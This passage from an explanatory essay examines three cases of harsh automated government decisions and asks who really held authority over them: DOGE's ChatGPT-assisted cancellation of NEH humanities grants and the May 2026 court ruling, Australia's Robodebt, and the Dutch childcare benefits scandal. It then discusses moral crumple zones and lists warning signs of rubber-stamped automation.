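Congress had given the power to make grants to the chair, and Michael McDonald was acting chair. Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written many of the explanations. On 1 April he objected by email that some of them showed no connection with DEI and gave no reason to cancel the project. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE drafted the cancellation notices, sent them from an account outside the agency and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

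McDonald later testified that he had made the final decisions, but he could not explain why some grants had survived when similar ones had not. McMahon concluded that McDonald's only real decision was to let DOGE use his name, which served as "a fig leaf".

People inside the agency could have seen several signs of trouble. The notices went out three weeks after the first meeting. Even if Fox and Cavanaugh had spent every working hour in between on the NEH, they would have had less than ten minutes for each grant. Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied none and that the claim was a tactic to speed things up. Some of the agency's managers wrote to recipients that DOGE had cancelled their grants.

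Recipients could see much less. The notices mentioned the agency's priorities and the president's agenda, but not ChatGPT. When grant recipients and scholarly associations sued, the government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed the selection criteria or the use of AI. A shared spreadsheet at the centre of the review was also missing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. After a court order in December 2025, the government produced about 3,700 more documents. In July 2025 McMahon had found that the plaintiffs were not yet likely to prove that DOGE lacked authority, but with the fuller record they won on that point.

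### What the court held

The judgment of 7 May 2026 rests on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, because the government withdrew money from private scholarship over its perceived viewpoint and its association with President Biden. They violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because DOGE picked out grants to cancel by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. No statute gave DOGE the power to choose which grants should end.

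None of these grounds prevents an agency from using AI. McMahon also did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the judgment does not establish that every grant needed an individual review. DOGE would still have lost on all three grounds if it had read all the applications by hand and applied the same criteria. If McDonald had typed the same question into ChatGPT himself and freely chosen to act on the replies, the objection to DOGE's authority would probably not have applied, but both constitutional objections would have. A more accurate model would not have helped either, because McMahon condemned the sensible labels as well as the absurd ones.

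The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon compared this with the excuse of a comedian's character, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", since DOGE had selected the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She held that when an agency adopts a model's classifications as part of an official action, they count as the government's own under the Constitution. This holding has the widest reach of any part of the ruling because it would apply equally to an agency that used a better model with more care.

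The judgment also shows why a high rate of agreement proves little by itself. NEH chairs had accepted their council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, and nobody suggested that they had stopped deciding. They trusted the recommendations because specialists had reviewed the proposals, Congress had given the council that job, and the chair remained free to disagree. Fox's near-total agreement with ChatGPT looks similar as a percentage, but ChatGPT had seen only a short description, and nobody had checked whether it could do the task well.

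McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately, because claims for money under a grant may belong in a different court. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, equal protection is one of the questions before the appeal court. In August McMahon told the government to hold back 2.5% of the funds in case the recipients' lawyers later win fees.

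The cancelled awards were worth over $100 million, and some recipients had planned their work around them. Elizabeth Kadetsky, a professor writing about a temple theft, says the NEH required her to take a year's leave from her university. Her $60,000 grant ended before the leave began.

### Robodebt in Australia

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, while the tax office records income for the whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two sets of records to find people who might have been overpaid. Where the department lacked better information, its system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's earnings in each fortnight.

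Suppose a student earned nothing from July to December, claimed a benefit and correctly reported no income. In January the student stopped claiming, took a job and earned A$13,000 by the end of June. That averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The system would therefore wrongly count A$6,500 as undeclared income for the 13 fortnights on the benefit, and calculate a debt from it.

Staff had long used annual averages to find cases worth checking. They would then look into the discrepancy and, if necessary, ask an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt the department largely dropped this work. It wrote to people asking them to explain the discrepancy, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, and used the average if they did not reply or could not find the evidence. This allowed it to begin up to 20,000 reviews a week, when it had previously begun about 20,000 a year.

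A senior civil servant held the legal power to decide and could delegate it to staff. Australian social security law also allowed that official to use a computer program to make decisions, and treated those decisions as the official's own. Automation was therefore lawful, but the department had no legal basis for treating an average as proof of fortnightly income. In effect, the ministers and managers who adopted the averaging rule in 2015 decided each debt, and no later official asked whether the particular person had earned the money.

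In 2014, lawyers in another department advised that the law did not permit debts based on averaging, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that an average could not establish a debt. The department did not appeal, and because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, other people with the same kind of debt did not hear about his rulings. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the department's leadership that it was claiming money people did not owe.

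Carney, a human reviewer, made good decisions that corrected the debts of the people who had appealed, but his rulings did not change the rule. Huq's argument that fixing a faulty system is better than offering each person a human appeal is strong here, although the tribunal's reasoning also showed where the fault lay. The department later had its staff do more to help people supply information, but staff still used the average when information was missing.

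The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and stopped relying on averages alone. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the government pursued them for debts. The Commission put the net cost of the scheme, which was meant to save money, at more than A$560 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

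### Australia's reforms

The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people should have a clear route to a review, that agencies should explain in plain language how they use automation, and that independent experts should be able to examine the rules inside the software. It also recommended a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted these recommendations and consulted on a framework between November 2024 and January 2025. Parliament had probably not passed a general law on the subject by early December 2026.

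A narrower change, an amendment to the Privacy Act, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make significant decisions. The duty also covers programs that do something substantially and directly related to such a decision, so an agency cannot avoid it just by having an official sign off on the decision. In this respect, the amendment covers more than the European rules on solely automated decisions.

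Disclosure alone would probably not have stopped Robodebt. By 2017 the press had given the scheme its name and lawyers were publicly questioning the averaging, but the department carried on for more than two years. An auditor who could require a lawful basis for the rule, and who did not report to the department, would have been more useful than further disclosure. Rules written only for AI would not have covered the scheme either, because its central calculation was a division by 26.

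### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents who use registered childcare can receive a benefit towards its cost. The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount later. For years it held that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the cost were entitled to nothing.

Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000 and the benefit covered €10,000 of it. The parents could prove they had paid all but €500 of the total. Under a proportionate settlement, they would have kept about €9,583 of the benefit and owed about €417. Instead, the Belastingdienst would demand the full €10,000. If it also classed them as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, as it often did without properly examining their circumstances, it could refuse them an ordinary repayment plan.

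From 2013 the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, used a risk model to help choose which applications to check. The model learned from past cases and scored each application for the likelihood of a mistake, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones. Until 2018 one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the Belastingdienst €2.75 million for its use of nationality data. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that caseworkers received no explanation of why an application had scored highly, so they did not know which details to check.

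People, rather than the model, chose some of the victims. A separate team looked for childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and the Belastingdienst then stopped the benefits of the agencies' customers. In 2014 it did this to more than 200 families connected with one agency in the Eindhoven area, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong. People also read the letters and receipts that parents sent in.

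These caseworkers were the authorised decision-makers, or acted for them, and they handled individual files. Yet most believed that the law left them no choice once they found a gap in the evidence. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed for years. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the Belastingdienst could set the benefit in proportion to the costs that parents had proved. The relevant law had not changed, so officials had had room for judgement all along, although the agency and the court had told them otherwise.

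There were clear warnings here too. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017 and recommended compensation. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Belastingdienst, wrote a memo advising that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. (In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.)

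Families lost homes and jobs while they tried to pay debts they mostly did not owe. In its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, civil servants, Parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000. Repairing the damage will cost billions of euros.

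The biased risk model and the all-or-nothing repayment rule both needed correcting, but the rule did more of the financial damage. A fairer model would have made an important difference by spreading the checks more evenly between Dutch and foreign parents, but the parents it selected could still have lost a whole year's benefit over a missing receipt. A proportionate rule would not have stopped the model from discriminating, but the typical mistake would have cost a family hundreds of euros instead of thousands.

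### Failures of the model, the rule and the authority

In each of the three cases, an agency sent out large numbers of harsh decisions that nobody had properly considered, but the causes were different.

| | Humanities grants | Robodebt | Childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the law put in charge | The NEH chair | A senior civil servant or delegated staff | Officials of the Belastingdienst |
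| Who settled the matter in practice | Two DOGE staff, with ChatGPT's answers | Whoever adopted the averaging rule | Managers and courts that enforced the all-or-nothing reading |
| Failure of the model | Many labels made no sense | None: the arithmetic was correct | Nationality affected the risk score |
| Failure of the rule | The criteria were unconstitutional | An average is not evidence of fortnightly income | A small gap in the evidence cost the whole benefit |
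| Failure of authority | DOGE had no power over the grants | The power to automate existed, but not the power to raise these debts | Officials had more discretion than they believed |

The rule failed in all three cases, and accuracy tests would have missed most of the failure. Testing ChatGPT's labels might have led DOGE to write a better definition of DEI, but DOGE had no right to use that definition either. Testers who checked the Robodebt software against its specification would have passed it. A planted-error test in the Netherlands would have had the same weakness, because caseworkers who took away a family's entire benefit over a missing €500 would have scored well on the agency's answer key.

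Somebody also has to ask whether the standard behind such tests is lawful and fair. In all three cases, the people who asked had little influence over those who could change it: an acting chair without real power, a tribunal member whose rulings were not published, and a legal adviser whose memo was filed away.

The failures of authority also call for different remedies, none of which a general instruction to keep a human in the loop would have supplied. McDonald needed the power to refuse and the courage to use it. Australian staff needed to go back to checking evidence before claiming a debt. Dutch caseworkers had the files but needed someone to tell them that the law allowed a smaller repayment.

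### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its owners. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes more than the confusing systems they suddenly had to deal with.

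A benefits clerk with five minutes per file and no access to the original records is in much the same position. If the agency calls that clerk the safeguard, it has settled in advance that the clerk will take the blame for wrong decisions.

In the humanities case, the attempt to shift blame involved both McDonald and the software. The notices carried McDonald's name and gave his email address for urgent questions, so angry recipients would naturally have blamed him. In court, the government pointed to the software instead, which is closer to the ethics sink that Schmitz and Bryson describe. McMahon attributed the decisions to DOGE rather than to McDonald or the software. But the plaintiffs had sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, and the judgment imposed no personal penalty on anyone. McDonald fits Elish's description only partly, because he did not control the process but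 let others use his name.

In Australia, responsibility eventually reached senior officials. An inquiry by the Public Service Commission found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants, including two former heads of department, had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate six people referred by the Royal Commission, but reversed that decision in February 2025. But the penalties were modest compared with the harm, and many of those responsible had already left the service.

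The whole Dutch government resigned, a serious but very broad political sanction. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also led the next government. Public prosecutors decided in January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation into the Belastingdienst. The parliamentary committee fairly concluded that nearly everyone shared the blame. When blame is shared that widely, it is hard to say what any one official should have done differently, and each can easily feel that someone else was responsible.

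Elish wrote about operators, but in both benefit scandals the claimants were nearest to the system and were harmed first. For years the Belastingdienst treated parents as fraudsters, and the Australian government treated correct reports of income as evidence of debt. An agency that requires citizens to disprove a computer's result is in effect making them check the system for errors, without pay and at their own risk.

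### Warning signs

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, just as the NEH chairs had good reasons for agreeing with their council, but several together justify a closer look.

- The timetable leaves only minutes for files that take much longer to read.
- The official who signs cannot explain why two similar cases ended differently, or does not know how the recommendation came about.
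- Nobody can name a case in which staff rejected the system's answer.
- An official objects to particular decisions, and people with no legal power over them go ahead anyway.
- The person affected has to disprove the result, even though the agency could check it more easily.
- The agency loses individual appeals and keeps applying the same rule to everyone else.
- Staff say that the law forces them to be harsh, but nobody can show them a recent legal opinion that confirms it.
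- A lawyer or caseworker has put a warning in writing, and it has not reached anyone who can stop the system.
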